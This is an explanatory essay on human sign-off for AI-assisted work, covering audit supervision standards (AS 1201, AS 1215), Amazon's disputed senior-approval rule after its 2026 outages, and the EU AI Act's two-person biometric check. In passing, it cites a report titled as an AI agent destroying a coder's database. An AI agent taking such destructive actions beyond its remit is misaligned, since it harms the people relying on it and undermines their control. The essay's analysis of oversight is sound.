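In an audit, junior staff do much of the detailed work of checking whether a company's accounts are fair. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. Its supervision standard, AS 1201, makes the engagement partner, who leads the audit, responsible for supervising the team, even when experienced team members help review the work.

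AS 1201 is more specific than Rule 5.1 about what a review must cover. The reviewer has to evaluate whether the staff performed and documented the work, whether the procedures achieved their objectives, and whether the results support the conclusions. Supervision should increase with the risk of a serious misstatement and decrease with the knowledge and skill of the person doing the work. A first-year auditor's work on a doubtful debt should therefore get closer attention than a manager's work on the office rent.

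Another standard, AS 1215, requires that an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit be able to understand from the file what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The file must also show who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. If a junior has an AI tool compare 200 invoices with a company's sales records, a note saying only "no exceptions found" would not meet this standard. The reviewer should be able to see which invoices the tool compared and how, and to open any of them.

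AS 1201 does not require the reviewer to open any of the invoices. The review is mainly of the audit file, and a language model can produce a file that looks complete. If the AI tool misread ten invoices and the junior accepted the result, the file could be clear and consistent but still wrong. The standard requires much more than a signature, but less than the English duty to go back to an authoritative source.

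Before an audit firm issues its opinion, an engagement quality reviewer from outside the team must also approve it. The reviewer evaluates the team's most significant judgements, mostly by talking to its members and reading their documents. Being outside the team makes the reviewer less likely to be swayed by loyalty or habit, but does little to help them find an error in the underlying evidence that the file doesn't show.

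These duties stay the same when staff use AI. PCAOB staff reported in 2024 that audit firms were using generative AI mostly for administration and research, and that firms expected people to remain responsible for the results. Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, found in 2025 that the largest firms were not formally monitoring how their automated tools affected audit quality. Without this monitoring, a firm cannot know whether its reviewers catch the tools' errors.

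Auditing has a safeguard that the other fields mostly lack. PCAOB inspectors regularly review finished audits and publish what they find. They choose many of these audits because they are risky, so the results don't give an overall error rate. But a partner who signs a file without reading it knows that an inspector may review it later.

### Amazon's disputed rule

Software engineers generally have no licensing body, and no general law sets who must approve a change to a shop's website. Each company makes its own rules, so outsiders are still unsure what Amazon decided about approvals in March 2026.

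Early that month, some customers could not check out or see prices on Amazon's website and app, and more than 22,000 people reported problems. On 10 March the company held a meeting about recent outages. Rogelberg, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that internal documents described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that each affected a large part of the system, and listed AI-assisted changes among the factors. A senior vice-president reportedly wrote in an email that the meeting would introduce further safeguards, including senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes.

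Amazon said this was a regular weekly meeting, only one of the incidents involved AI, and none involved AI-written code. It also denied requiring the sign-off. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, adds that CNBC also saw the documents and reported that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

The two accounts don't fully contradict each other. An executive could have proposed the rule in an email, and the company could then have dropped it or limited it to a few teams. The deletion could have been an attempt to hide AI's role or the correction of a mistake. The evidence is a reported plan and Amazon's denial that it is in force, so the company is a poor example of an established sign-off rule, although commentators often treat it as one.

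Amazon also said that its systems had allowed a user's error to have a broader impact than it should have. If so, a different remedy is to limit how far any single change can spread, which would help no matter who made or approved the error.

The reported rule covered only junior and mid-level staff, so nobody would have had to check senior engineers' work. The review at Butler Snow had the same gap. In a 2025 survey by the software company Fastly, which Nolan cites, senior engineers shipped nearly two and a half times as much AI-generated code as junior ones, though they may well be better at spotting its faults.

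A company's software can block a change until a named senior clicks "approve", but it cannot verify that the senior read the change. An anonymous Amazon engineer told Nolan that people have become so reliant on AI that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". That is one person's impression, but a rule that requires only approval would not stop people from skipping the review, and reviewers with twice as many changes to approve have a strong incentive to approve them quickly.

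Even a careful reading may not catch an error in AI output. David Loker of CodeRabbit, which sells code-review software, described AI-written code that looked valid but rested on wrong assumptions about the company's own systems. It might have passed a quick review, but it would have crashed the database. To catch such a fault, a sign-off rule would have to make the reviewer check the code against the database, for instance by requiring a test on a realistic copy.

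### Two people for every biometric match

The European Union's AI Act is one of the few laws that require two people to check an AI system's output. The requirement, in Article 14(5), covers remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd by comparing it with a database. The organisation using the system may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt police, border, migration and asylum authorities, the most likely users of such systems, where it considers the requirement disproportionate.

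The Act originally set this requirement to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for such systems until December 2027 at the latest, so organisations should check the amended timetable.

The word "separately" makes Article 14(5) stricter than most sign-off rules, since one person can't just approve the other's conclusion. But as with a junior and a reviewer, the second check removes few wrong matches if the same lookalikes fool both people. Requiring two confirmations also discards more correct matches. If each checker rejects 10 of every 100 correct matches, the pair rejects between 10 and 20.

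Both checkers also start from the system's suggestion, so both can anchor on it. According to the Act's introductory notes, automatic logs of the two verifications could be sufficient, but a log can record two clicks without showing that either person compared the faces. An organisation could test the checkers by mixing in known false matches and counting how many each person confirms.

The requirement also applies only when the system identifies someone. If it fails to recognise a person who is in the database, neither checker sees the case.
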